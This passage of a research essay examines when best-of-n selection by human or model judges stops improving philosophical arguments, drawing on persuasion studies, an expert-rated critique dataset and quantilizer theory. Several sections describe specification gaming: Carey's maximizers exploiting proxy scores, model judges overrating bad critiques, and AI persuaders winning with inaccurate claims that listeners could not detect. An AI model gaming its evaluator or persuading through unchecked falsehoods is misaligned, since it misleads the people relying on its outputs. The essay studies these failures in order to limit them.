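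Selection helped the leading commercial models less. It had no measurable effect on them in the second experiment and added 0.8 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.6. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies varied less, so the predictor had less to choose from. This fits the earlier formula, in which the gain from a given n is proportional to the spread of scores. If a model writes 64 nearly identical objections, selecting among them has little benefit or risk.

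Choosing at every turn adds up to a large KL distance. Picking the best of 12 adds 1.57 nats per turn, so over an average conversation of seven turns the chatbot moved about 11 nats from its base distribution. Moving that far by choosing a single text would require roughly 160,000 drafts. The modest gain of 2.3 points is another reason not to treat KL distance as a measure of persuasiveness.

The predictor probably did not favour false claims for being false. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of AI persuasion to the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and think that inaccuracy may be a by-product. That explanation is less convincing for selection than for prompting, because selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation among the open models. Across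 prompts, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the added claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. Unless extra claims matter much more when a predictor chooses them, the predictor must have also selected for something else that people respond to.

### More claims, true or false

The four experiments mentioned earlier, from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers prompted the models to provide information but didn't use a predictor to select replies, so the results concern persuasive models in general, not best-of-n selection. The AI systems changed people's agreement with policy statements by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours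 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI's messages to a debater's length and speed. The AI then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

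Listeners seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. These results are better evidence that listeners' judgment failed than the AI's victory over the debaters is. However, Hackenburg and colleagues report that some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

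When the researchers contacted participants in the policy experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. An approval score given just after reading could similarly overstate how much support an argument will have later. But people may have forgotten what they heard, so the decline is not evidence that they thought the arguments over and rejected them.

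### Evaluators nobody can correct

In these experiments, the researchers could show that an evaluator was wrong by opening the story, running the program or checking the claim. No such check can show that a panel was wrong to approve of a flawed objection to utilitarianism. Wen and colleagues could pay people for correct verdicts, but a researcher in philosophy could pay only for agreement with other raters or with a chosen expert. The researcher could at least select judges as Khan and colleagues did, by their agreement with each other and the quality of their explanations, which doesn't require an answer key.

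These studies found evaluators favoring length, trusting authoritative-looking evidence and missing subtle fallacies. These weaknesses don't depend on whether a question has a known answer, so they could easily affect philosophical ratings too. It is much harder to infer how large the effects would be. Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't see the story, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators had little time to search the passage. Someone rating an objection to utilitarianism usually has the whole argument in front of them and can reread it. Philosophical arguments also rely less on checkable claims, which political chatbots use in large numbers.

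The benefit of an opponent may be smaller in philosophy. Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote the story, and software checked whether each quotation was genuine. When the debaters could argue but not quote, the judge model's accuracy fell, because it was easier to lie. When they could only quote, accuracy was higher than when they could do both. Quotations can show what a utilitarian author wrote, but not whether the author was right, and most of a philosophical case is the kind of argument without quotations that helped the wrong side in these tests.

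Choosing among objections also differs from judging a debate between two answers. Khan and colleagues' debaters defended incompatible answers, one of which was right. The 64 objections to utilitarianism are all on the same side, several may be sound, and a sound one need not refute the theory. Kenton and colleagues' critic is a closer match, and here it would attack each objection before the panel scored it. But the panel would then also have to judge how persuasive the critic was, and without an answer key the researcher couldn't tell whether the critic was exposing bad objections or making good ones look bad.

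## Philosophical arguments: what ratings show and where quality should peak

Philosophical arguments have no answer key, and careful expert ratings are the nearest substitute. Cooper and colleagues collected 442 texts that each defend a position, in fields such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind, together with 951 critiques of those texts. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The paper bears the date September 2025 and appeared online in July 2026. Each of its 1,458 expert ratings consists of seven scores from 0 to 1:

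- Centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness: how much of what the critique says is true.
- Clarity: whether a careful reader can pin down what it means.
- Dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing.
- Single issue: whether it sticks to one point.
- Overall: how good the critique is, all things considered.

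The overall score starts from the product of centrality and strength. A product of 0.25 means the critique should reduce a convinced reader's confidence in the position by a quarter. Raters then adjust for insight, clarity and errors. Appeals to authority earn nothing for strength, so a critique of dualism based only on the fact that most philosophers reject it gets a strength score of 0, however clear the writing is.

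### How far the experts agree

Two of the raters, Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld, scored the same 209 critiques. Their ratings differed by an average of 0.139 on an error measure that gives most weight to the overall score and the product of centrality and strength. GPT-5, the best model judge in the paper, differed from Cooper by 0.208 on those critiques.

In the test on 52 critiques mentioned earlier, four people rated the whole set and two more rated part of it. They then met for seven to eight hours to discuss their disagreements. Individual raters were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the group's final average before the discussion and 0.058 to 0.069 away afterwards. GPT-5 was 0.169 away.

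Raters were instructed to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not because others disagreed. But the raters were colleagues with similar interests, and one of them rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so the dataset largely records one philosopher's judgment. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. They also report that raters held opposite views on one critique's conclusion but gave its strength similar scores. This is consistent with people being able to weigh arguments without settling the question, though it is a single case.

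Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was over a critique of the claim that only other people's interference can make someone unfree. The objection is that it would be odd to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Raters scored the critique from 0.35 to 0.78 overall, depending on how compelling they found this comparison. Objections to utilitarianism often rest on cases like this, so selecting them by approval will partly select for intuitions that the panel happens to share.

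### How well models rank critiques

Best-of-n selection needs a judge that can order critiques of the same position. Cooper and colleagues tested judges on 856 pairs of such critiques. When a judge put a pair in the wrong order, its loss was the difference between the two human ratings, so reversing a 0.9 and a 0.1 added 0.8, while reversing a 0.45 and a 0.43 added only 0.02. GPT-5 had the lowest average loss, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scoring. Random scoring loses about half of the total rating difference, so GPT-5 lost roughly 23% of it.

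Letting a model reason at length before scoring hardly helped. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over. The finding may already be out of date. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later write-up that uses the same dataset, reports an error for Claude Opus 4.8 of 0.065 without extended reasoning and 0.050 with it.

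The dataset has also grown, to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026 (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Their index combines it with two other tests. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and they estimate that noise in the human ratings limits the achievable score to about 91.

According to Epoch AI, the dataset's current headline score is the correlation, across all critiques, between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. This score can be misleading for choosing among drafts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) shows that agreement pooled across many prompts can overstate how well a judge chooses between answers to one prompt. For example, a judge might have learned only that critiques of sloppy positions tend to succeed and critiques of careful ones tend to fail.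 Its ratings would correlate well with the experts' but would not help in choosing among 64 objections to utilitarianism. The older ranking error avoids this problem because it compares only critiques of the same position.

### A worthless critique that scored 0.9

One position in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", that is, a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
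2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". But premise 1 only reports what someone believes, so a reader with no moral views could accept it. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05. Another critique is that the "ought" is in premise 2. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. This critique received the near-perfect scores mentioned earlier.

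Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 overall, with 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. In its reasoning, it wrote that premise 1 describes a belief, then asserted that the premise smuggled in moral content anyway. Cooper and colleagues consider this one of the model's largest mistakes, but a fairly typical kind, since the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing a model worked examples prevented some such mistakes.

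Suppose a researcher had a model write 64 critiques of this position and let Claude Opus 4 choose the best. Opus 4's scores for the bad critique matched the experts' exactly on centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue. But a competent writer can get nearly full marks on these four dimensions in most drafts, so they do little to separate the leading ones. The choice then depends on strength and correctness, which Opus 4 misjudged. Its errors don't cancel out, because choosing the highest-scoring draft favors bad critiques that it overrates over good ones that it underrates. One overrated draft among the 64 may be enough to make it choose a bad critique.

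The bad critique is also easy to write, because it repeats a familiar reply to arguments of this type. A model that rates this reply highly when judging is likely to produce it when writing, so using the same model or closely related models for both tasks probably makes this kind of error more common among the drafts.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gives an idea of how often a judge makes such errors. The judge was Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, and the test included 58 model-written critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or lower. Before training on expert ratings, the judge gave them 0.72 on average and gave 29% of them at least 0.9. It gave scores that high to only 10% of 42 equally bad human-written critiques. After training on a few hundred rated critiques, it gave no critique in either group 0.9 or more. Most of the improvement remained when the experimenters had the critiques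 reworded, so the judge had learned more than the wording of its training examples.

Cooper and colleagues chose some of the critiques by how their own model judges had scored them, so the 29% does not measure how often ordinary bad critiques fool a judge. But best-of-n selection filters drafts in a similar way, so the figure may be a fair warning about the drafts it selects.

### A model trained on its own moral judgments

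Someone who wants better moral arguments could also train a model to write arguments that a judge prefers. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet did this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), using the small model Gemma-4 4B as both writer and judge.

1. A larger model extracted 156 moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, and a logic program confirmed that, as formalized, no action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties.
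2. For each dilemma, the small model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or care ethics.
3. The same model compared all 28 pairs of arguments, each in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
4. Reinforcement learning made the winning kinds of argument more likely, with penalties for length and for moving too far from the original model.

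The judge was reasonable by the usual standard of agreement with human raters. On 15,000 pairs of short arguments written by people, it matched the raters' preference 78.5% of the time, excluding pairs on which it was undecided. The figure was 93.3% where the human preference was strongest. The researchers then tested the trained model's moral judgment on material it had not seen.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
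|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous cases that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Replies to requests for advice that avoided being direct | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Conflicts in which the model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Fables matched with the right moral, out of five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

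The model became more decisive and consistent, but its judgments were no more accurate. Its prose also became more decisive, with more "must" and "should" and fewer words like "because" and "though". Within each group of eight arguments, words such as "must" earned the most reward of any stylistic feature. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the most readily available premise, which is the one the user supplied. Adding four chosen examples to the prompt, without any training, had a similar but stronger effect. Verdict flips fell to 2.1%, and acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%.

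Part of this study applies fairly directly to selection, because the judge compared eight drafts of the same argument. Before the length penalty, a draft one standard deviation longer than the others earned 0.30 standard deviations more reward. If that relation is linear, the best of eight drafts would be about 0.4 standard deviations longer than average. This bias is mild, and picking from eight drafts would not by itself produce the changes in the table.

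The remaining evidence is weaker because the study used one small model and ran each version of the training once. Two variants, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, showed the same split between consistency and accuracy, so the split is less likely to be due to chance. The accuracy loss on fables is only 3 points. More importantly, nobody measured whether the arguments got better or worse. A model could learn to argue well for an assigned framework while getting worse at matching fables with morals.

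### Estimating the peak

A limited search found no study that varied n when selecting philosophical arguments and measured their quality independently. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* lists optimizing models against its judge as a next step and expects them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Until someone runs such an experiment, researchers can only estimate from assumptions where quality peaks.

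The earlier worked example, in which flawed arguments have a quality of −2 and outscore every sound one, works for any share p of persuasive flawed arguments. With κ again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the winner's expected quality is

(1 − p)ⁿ × κ/√2 − 2 × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

| Share of persuasive flawed arguments | Best number of drafts | Chance that this batch contains one | Expected quality at the peak | No better than a random draft after about |
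|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 19% | −0.06 | 4 drafts |
| 1% | 11 | 10% | 0.80 | 60 drafts |
| 0.1% | 70 | 7% | 1.43 | 750 drafts |
| 0.01% | 500 | 5% | 1.95 | 8,500 drafts |

At a share of 10%, selection barely helps. Two drafts are slightly better than one, whose expected quality is −0.20, and four are slightly worse. Each tenfold drop in the share multiplies the number of drafts at which quality peaks by between five and seven. In every row, a batch of that size is still very likely to contain no persuasive flawed argument, so a researcher who adds drafts until flawed arguments win regularly has gone well past the peak.

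The results for the judge described above suggest which rows might apply when a model does the scoring. Suppose one draft in ten is junk. If the judge gives top scores to 29% of the junk, about 3% of all drafts are persuasive but flawed, and quality peaks at 5 drafts. The trained judge gave top scores to none of 58 junk critiques, but a judge that gives top scores to 5% of junk would also get that result about one time in twenty. At that 5% rate, 0.5% of all drafts would be persuasive but flawed and quality would peak near 20 drafts, so with the trained judge the peak is probably at 20 or beyond.

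These figures are rough. One in ten is a guess, 29% is probably too high for ordinary junk, and a draft that scores 0.9 doesn't beat every sound draft. Still, the figures suggest that an untrained model judge could start doing harm within the first dozen drafts, and that a modest number of expert ratings might move the peak a long way. There is no comparable test for a panel of human experts, because their own ratings define what counts as junk.

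### What sets the share

The share of arguments that are flawed but fool the raters depends on how often the model writes a flawed argument, multiplied by how often such an argument fools them. A more skilled writer lowers the first rate but may raise the second. Drucker and Mahowald had models propose counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts, a standard task in philosophy, and experts judged many of them invalid. Flawed drafts are therefore still common in at least one kind of philosophical writing.

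Model-written philosophy can also be very persuasive. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) reports repeated yearly tests in which philosophers rated anonymous answers by an AI system and by human experts. The AI's answers eventually received higher ratings, even for philosophical depth and originality. In interviews over the same period, however, the philosophers became more sceptical about the AI's capacity for philosophy. Either the answers were better or they only seemed deep, and blind ratings can't show which. If a better model writes half as many flawed arguments but each is twice as likely to convince, the share of convincing arguments that are flawed stays the same, and so does the amount of selection at which quality peaks.

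The raters' expertise mainly affects the second rate. An experiment on code suggests that expertise has to include the ability to do the task oneself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), models judged 1,920 candidate programs, 16 per problem, without seeing the results of running them. When judges had to commit to their own solution first, they became more reliable if they could solve the problem and less reliable if they could not. Whether approval exceeded the true success rate among the selected programs depended more on how strict the instructions were than on the programs. A researcher could ask raters to write down what they think is wrong with utilitarianism before they read any drafts, and tell them to be strict. The code results suggest that writing down their own objections first would help experts and might hurt novices.

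Longer arguments have more steps at which raters can miss a flaw. If each step has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious mistake that raters overlook, quality should peak near 70 drafts for a one-step argument. With ten steps, the chance of such a mistake is about 1%, and the peak is back at 11 drafts. But raters may fill in the gaps in short critiques. Cooper and colleagues found it hard to score vague critiques that pointed towards a good objection without quite making it. Sometimes a model's critique made a correct point, seemingly by accident, but the next sentence showed a misunderstanding of it. Critiques that had to spell out more were harder to read charitably. A moderately long draft that states every step may be the safest to select.

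Training on approval has some of the same effect as selecting by approval. In an ideal case, if training makes each draft as good, by the panel's standards, as the best of 4 drafts from the original model, then the best of n drafts from the trained model is equivalent to the best of 4n from the original. In the 1% example, that moves the peak from 11 drafts to about 3. If training makes each draft as good as the best of 64, the model is already past the peak, and choosing a draft at random is better than selecting by approval. Real training uses other raters, usually members of the public asking everyday questions. Their tastes differ from a philosophy panel's, so only part of the effect carries over. People outside the companies can't easily tell how much, which is a reason for caution about the larger values of n in the table.

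### Why the peak may be far out, or absent

Every row of the table makes the harshest possible assumption, that persuasive flawed arguments outscore all sound ones. Relaxing it can remove the peak in expected quality. Suppose that the flawed 1% all score exactly 3 above the average sound draft, and that about 1.7% of sound drafts score higher. The chance that a flawed argument wins then rises to 17% at around 46 drafts, but falls to 3% by 200 because batches that large nearly always contain a sound draft that outscores it. Expected quality keeps rising as the number of drafts increases.

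Something like this could well be true of expert ratings. A brilliant objection to utilitarianism has real merits that a careful reader can notice, and there may be a limit to how good a fallacy can look. The experts' scores for the two is-ought critiques, close to 1 and close to 0, are consistent with this. But rating scales have a maximum, which weakens the argument. If 1% of drafts are excellent, another 1% are deceptive and both kinds get full marks, the winner of a large batch is about equally likely to be either, and its expected quality is close to that of a random draft.

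Results in other fields are also fairly encouraging. In the earlier experiments with checkable answers, most curves were still rising at 32 or 256 drafts. The comparison is imperfect because a philosophical argument aims to convince its reader, while a mathematical answer need not.

Average quality can keep rising with more drafts while bad selections also become more common. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes selection among film-review texts for 1,000 prompts. As the number of drafts per prompt rose from 1 to 32, average true quality rose, but the number of unacceptable texts that the scorer wrongly passed as good also rose, from 104 to 210. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because more drafts give each prompt more chances to yield a text that passes. For a researcher whose selected arguments go on to influence other people, such errors might matter more than average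 quality.

### Looking for a peak without an answer key

To test for a decline in quality, an experimenter can take a strong objection, break one step, and put the damaged version into a batch of ordinary drafts. If it wins more often as the batch grows, the raters can be fooled. The two is-ought critiques are a natural model because they open almost identically but target different premises. The test needs realistic batch sizes because the judges in *Time to REFLECT* did worse when choosing from several versions than when comparing two.

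Planting flaws in arguments can show how persuasive those flaws are, but not how often the model produces them, so it gives only one of the two quantities needed to calculate the share. Experimenters can also plant only flaws they have thought of, and selection may favour mistakes they would not have thought of.

A second method is to have a slower, stronger panel rate the winners from small and large batches without knowing which batch size each came from. In the 1% example, expected quality drops from 0.80 at 11 drafts to −0.08 at 64. A panel that made no errors would need the winners on about 50 questions at each batch size to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and a real panel would need more. Fifty questions at each size makes about 100 arguments, twice as many as Cooper and colleagues discussed in their seven to eight hours of meetings.

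The same panel could estimate the share directly. Finding no persuasive flawed arguments in 3,000 random drafts would show with about 95% confidence that the share is below 0.1%, but reading them all would take one person 250 to 750 hours. The panel could save time by reading only the 30 of these drafts that the usual approval predictor scores highest. If one draft in a thousand is flawed and outscores the sound ones, about three of those 30 will be flawed.

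Discussion seems to improve judgment. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half accepted for oral presentation and half rejected. Their ratings came closer to the human reviewers' verdicts after deliberation. But those verdicts are also a form of approval. A slow panel will miss any mistake that its members share with the first panel, so its ratings could keep rising with n while true quality fell.

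Rebuttals test an argument harder than rereading does. A person or another model writes the best reply to each winning objection, and the raters score the objection again after reading the reply. If winners from larger batches lose more of their score, their original scores may have depended on the raters not thinking of the reply. The comparison needs a control group that rates the objection again without seeing the reply, because the regressional loss on a second rating also grows with batch size.

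Rebuttals can also mislead. A persuasive but bad reply will lower the score of a sound objection, and Kenton and colleagues describe experiments in which some critics won with spurious points. It may also be unclear how many replies the raters should consider. One critique in the dataset relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it is bad for some particular person. Many people find that view attractive at first, but it has well-known difficulties. Cooper and colleagues didn't always agree on how far such difficulties should lower the score. A lower score after rebuttal might therefore mean that an objection was shallow, or only that it is part of a long-running debate.

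Consistency checks are the easiest option and the least informative. The *Conceptual Reasoning Index* includes one, which tests, for example, whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Failing such a check is a good reason to distrust a judge, but passing is only weak evidence that its judgments are right. The model trained on its own judgments flipped its verdicts half as often, yet its accuracy fell. A judge would also pass a consistency check if it found the "ought" in Aunt Dahlia's first premise every time, in whatever order it read the critiques.

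## Quantilizers and other caps on selection

In the 1% example, best-of-n selection helps most at 11 drafts and does harm after 60, but a researcher without an answer key can't tell when more drafts start to lower quality. A selection cap is a limit, fixed in advance, on how strongly approval may influence the choice. The best-known design is the quantilizer, which ranks everything the model could write by approval and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.10, the researcher in effect draws objections to utilitarianism until one scores in the top tenth, and keeps it no matter how far above the threshold it scores.

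Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She was concerned with AI agents that maximize a goal that omits something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's remedy was to start from a distribution of actions that people might ordinarily take and choose at random from the best of them.

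### The guarantee

Let D(y) be the probability that the model writes draft y, and Q(y) the probability that the quantilizer returns it. Let c(y) ≥ 0 be the harm that draft y would do.

1. The top fraction q of the base distribution has a total probability of q. Picking at random from it divides each draft's base probability by q, so a draft inside the top fraction has Q(y) = D(y)/q.
2. A draft outside it has Q(y) = 0, and one on the boundary falls somewhere in between. So Q(y) is at most D(y)/q for every draft.
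3. Expected harm is the sum of Q(y)·c(y) over all drafts. Because c(y) is never negative, replacing Q(y) with D(y)/q can only increase the sum.

Therefore

Σ Q(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(y)·c(y)

The expected harm of a quantilizer's draft is at most 1/q times that of an unselected draft, or 10 times for q = 0.10 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The proof assumes nothing about approval, so the bound holds however badly the panel judges. If harm is 1 for a persuasive flawed argument and 0 for anything else, expected harm is the chance of picking a persuasive flawed argument. When 1% of drafts are of this kind, a quantilizer with q = 0.10 picks one at most 10% of the time.

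Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee. It makes no draft more than n times as likely to be chosen, so expected harm is at most n times that of an unselected draft. A limit of 10 drafts therefore caps selection by the same factor as a quantilizer with q = 0.10.

A quantilizer gains more approval than best-of-n for the same factor. If scores are normally distributed, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10 averages 1.54. Best-of-n needs about 16 drafts to match the quantilizer, which raises its factor to 16. Taylor proved that no method with the same ceiling can do better than a quantilizer. A quantilizer with a factor of 10 gives the full tenfold boost to the highest-scoring drafts until the probabilities add up to 1, which raises average approval as far as possible without making any draft more than 10 times as likely. Best-of-10 averages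 less because it gives nearly the full boost only to the very highest-scoring drafts.

At equal KL distance, however, best-of-n gains more approval than a quantilizer. A quantilizer with q = 0.10 has a KL distance of log 10, or 2.30 nats. Best-of-26 has about the same KL distance and gains 1.98 standard deviations of approval. But the ceiling is the better measure for limiting harm, because KL distance can be small even when a few rare drafts become much more likely.

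### Choosing from a real batch

A version of the quantilizer is easy to build for text. The researcher draws N drafts, has them scored, and picks at random from the top k. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design, which may be true of agents acting in the world. A commenter in the forum discussion *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* recalls that the top-k approximation has good guarantees, but not how good they are. The guarantee on expected harm carries over exactly. The batch contains N·D(y) copies of draft y on average, and each copy has at most a 1 in k chance of being picked, so no draft becomes more than N/k times as likely as it was under D.

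Someone who already has scores for 64 objections could therefore roll a die to choose among the top six. The factor would be 64/6, or about 10.7, instead of 64.

A fixed pass mark is similar but less safe. If the researcher picks at random from all drafts that score at least 90, then q is whatever share of drafts reaches 90. The factor is 10 on a question where one draft in ten passes, and 200 where one in 200 passes. Choosing among drafts within a few points of the best has the same weakness, since very few drafts may score that high, and in the 1% example they might all be flawed.

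A model may write 40 versions of the trolley objection among its 64 drafts, and six of them may fill the top six places. Merging near-duplicates before selection would prevent this, but it would also change the base distribution. An argument that the model wrote once would count as much as one that it wrote 40 times, so a rare flawed argument's chance of being picked could rise by more than the factor that the researcher had planned for. Without merging, the guarantee covers families of similar drafts as well as single drafts. A family that makes up 1% of the base distribution makes up at most N/k per cent of the picks.

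### The 1% example under a cap

In the 1% example, persuasive flawed arguments have a quality of −2 and outscore every sound draft. The top tenth of all drafts therefore consists of the flawed 1% and the best-scoring 9%, which is one in eleven of the sound drafts. Those sound drafts score 1.80 standard deviations above the average sound draft, and their average quality is 1.80/√2, or 1.27. The quantilizer's expected quality is

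0.9 × 1.27 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.945

Best-of-n selection peaks at 0.795 with 11 drafts. The risk of choosing a flawed argument is almost the same there (10.5%), but the sound winners have an average quality of only 1.12. With 26 drafts, which gives the same KL distance as the quantilizer, best-of-n falls to 0.62.

| Fraction q | Chance that the pick is flawed | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% | 0.52 |
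| 0.20 | 5% | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 50% | −0.06 |
| 0.01 | 100% | −2.00 |

The value q = 0.10 happens to be close to the best. At q = 0.01, every pick is flawed. The guarantee still holds, but it gives no protection because it limits the chance of a flawed pick to at most 100 × 1%, which is 100%.

The practical version keeps most of the benefit. A random pick from the top 6 of 64 drafts has an expected quality of about 0.91, compared with −0.08 for the highest-scoring draft. A random pick from the top two of 20 drafts gives about 0.86, and one rater could read all 20 in two to five hours.

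These figures are for a researcher who knows the share of flawed arguments. The next table shows how rules chosen for one share perform at another. An unselected draft has a quality of −0.20 if the share is 10%, and close to zero at the other two shares.

| Rule | 10% flawed | 1% flawed | 0.1% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick from top 50% | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Best of 2 | −0.06 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
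| Random pick from top 10% | −2.00 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| Best of 11 | −1.02 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| Random pick from top 1.5% | −2.00 | −0.65 | 1.55 |
| Best of 70 | −2.00 | −0.18 | 1.43 |

When q suits the share of flawed arguments, the quantilizer beats best-of-n by 0.12 to 0.16. When that share is ten times larger than expected, the quantilizer usually does worse than best-of-n, because flawed arguments fill most or all of the fraction it picks from, while a best-of-n batch of 11 may contain none by chance. The cap therefore helps only if q is set well, and setting q too high is safer than setting it too low. If the true share is 0.1%, picking from the top 10% does 0.34 worse than picking from the top 1.5%. If the true share is 1%, picking from the top 1.5% does 1.60 worse than picking from the top 10%.

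Another option is to discard the very top as well. A commenter in *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* asks whether sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles might be better than sampling from the top tenth. Someone replies that a lower region would probably contain bad actions too. In the 1% example, skipping the top 2% and choosing from the next 8% would remove every flawed argument and raise expected quality to 1.20. If there were no flawed arguments, the same rule would lower expected quality only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.12. But the calculation depends on flawed arguments being at the very top. If they are spread through the top tenth, trimming discards the best sound arguments and removes few of the flawed ones.

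### When quantilizing pays

Taylor's guarantee limits harm but doesn't promise that a quantilizer's picks will be better than a random draft. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) works out when they are. He treats a draft's true quality as its approval score plus a hidden term, which is negative when the panel overrates the draft. If the panel never underrates a draft and overrates drafts by k points on average over the base distribution, then the average quality of the quantilizer's picks is at least their average approval minus k/q.

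Suppose that approval and quality share a 100-point scale, that approval averages 60 with a standard deviation of 15, and that k is 2 points. An unselected draft then has an expected quality of 58. Picks from the top tenth have an average approval of 86, and overrating can account for at most 20 of those points, so their quality averages at least 66. The top quarter has a higher guarantee, 79 − 8 = 71. The top 2% has no useful guarantee, because overrating could account for as much as 100 points. If the panel overrates by 3 points on average instead of 2, the guarantee for the top tenth falls slightly below the expected quality of an unselected draft.

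Panels also underrate arguments, especially unfamiliar or difficult ones. If a panel can underrate drafts by up to c points, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. In the example with k = 2, allowing for underrating of up to 5 points lowers the guarantee for the top tenth from 66 to 21. Carey shows that if the hidden term has no limit in either direction, only a draft taken without selection has any guarantee. If overrating has a limit but underrating has none, the best guarantee comes from either taking the top draft or not selecting at all, depending on the numbers. A 100-point scale limits overrating to 100 points, but that limit is too loose to help someone who takes the top draft.

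These are worst cases, but Carey also ran experiments on three simulated control tasks. In the first, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the true goal was to keep hopping and move forward. In the second, the score was pinball points, and the true goal excluded a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. In the third, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, while the true goal was to reach the finish line quickly. Carey built quantilizers by training a model to imitate only the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. He compared them with a model that imitated all the demonstrations and with one trained to maximize the score.

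The maximizer exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved better true performance. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better on the hopping task, but larger values of q barely helped there, and quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. The theory also failed to predict where quantilizers would do best, since only the pinball task met the conditions for the guarantee, but they did best at hopping. Part of the problem may be that a strict quantilizer learns from few examples, since 1% of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations is only 38. Picking from existing drafts avoids that problem because it doesn't require training a new model.

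In a forum post from the same year, *When to Use Quantilization*, Carey describes the favourable case as a sweet spot of actions that are fairly common and much better than average. Whether objections to utilitarianism have such a sweet spot depends on the model writing them. A quantilizer with q = 0.10 may find a sharp objection if one draft in ten is sharp, but no mild cap will find one if only one draft in ten thousand is.

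### Would a cap work for philosophical arguments?

Taylor's safety argument starts from actions that people would ordinarily take, but the drafts in a batch come from a model that developers have usually trained on human approval. MIRI warns that the method depends strongly on which distribution is chosen. In the ideal case described earlier, where training makes each draft as good by the panel's standards as the best of 4 from the original model, a flawed share of 1% becomes 3.9%. The top tenth is then 39% flawed. The guarantee still holds, since it applies to whatever distribution the drafts come from, but the limit it sets is now ten times 3.9% instead of ten times 1%.

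As a remedy, a commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* suggests drawing from a language model not yet trained on approval, but expects the results to be too poor in practice. That seems likely for philosophy, because such a model imitates all kinds of writing, including bad student essays. It is probably better to keep the trained model and estimate the share of its drafts that are flawed, since the calculation doesn't depend on how that share arose.

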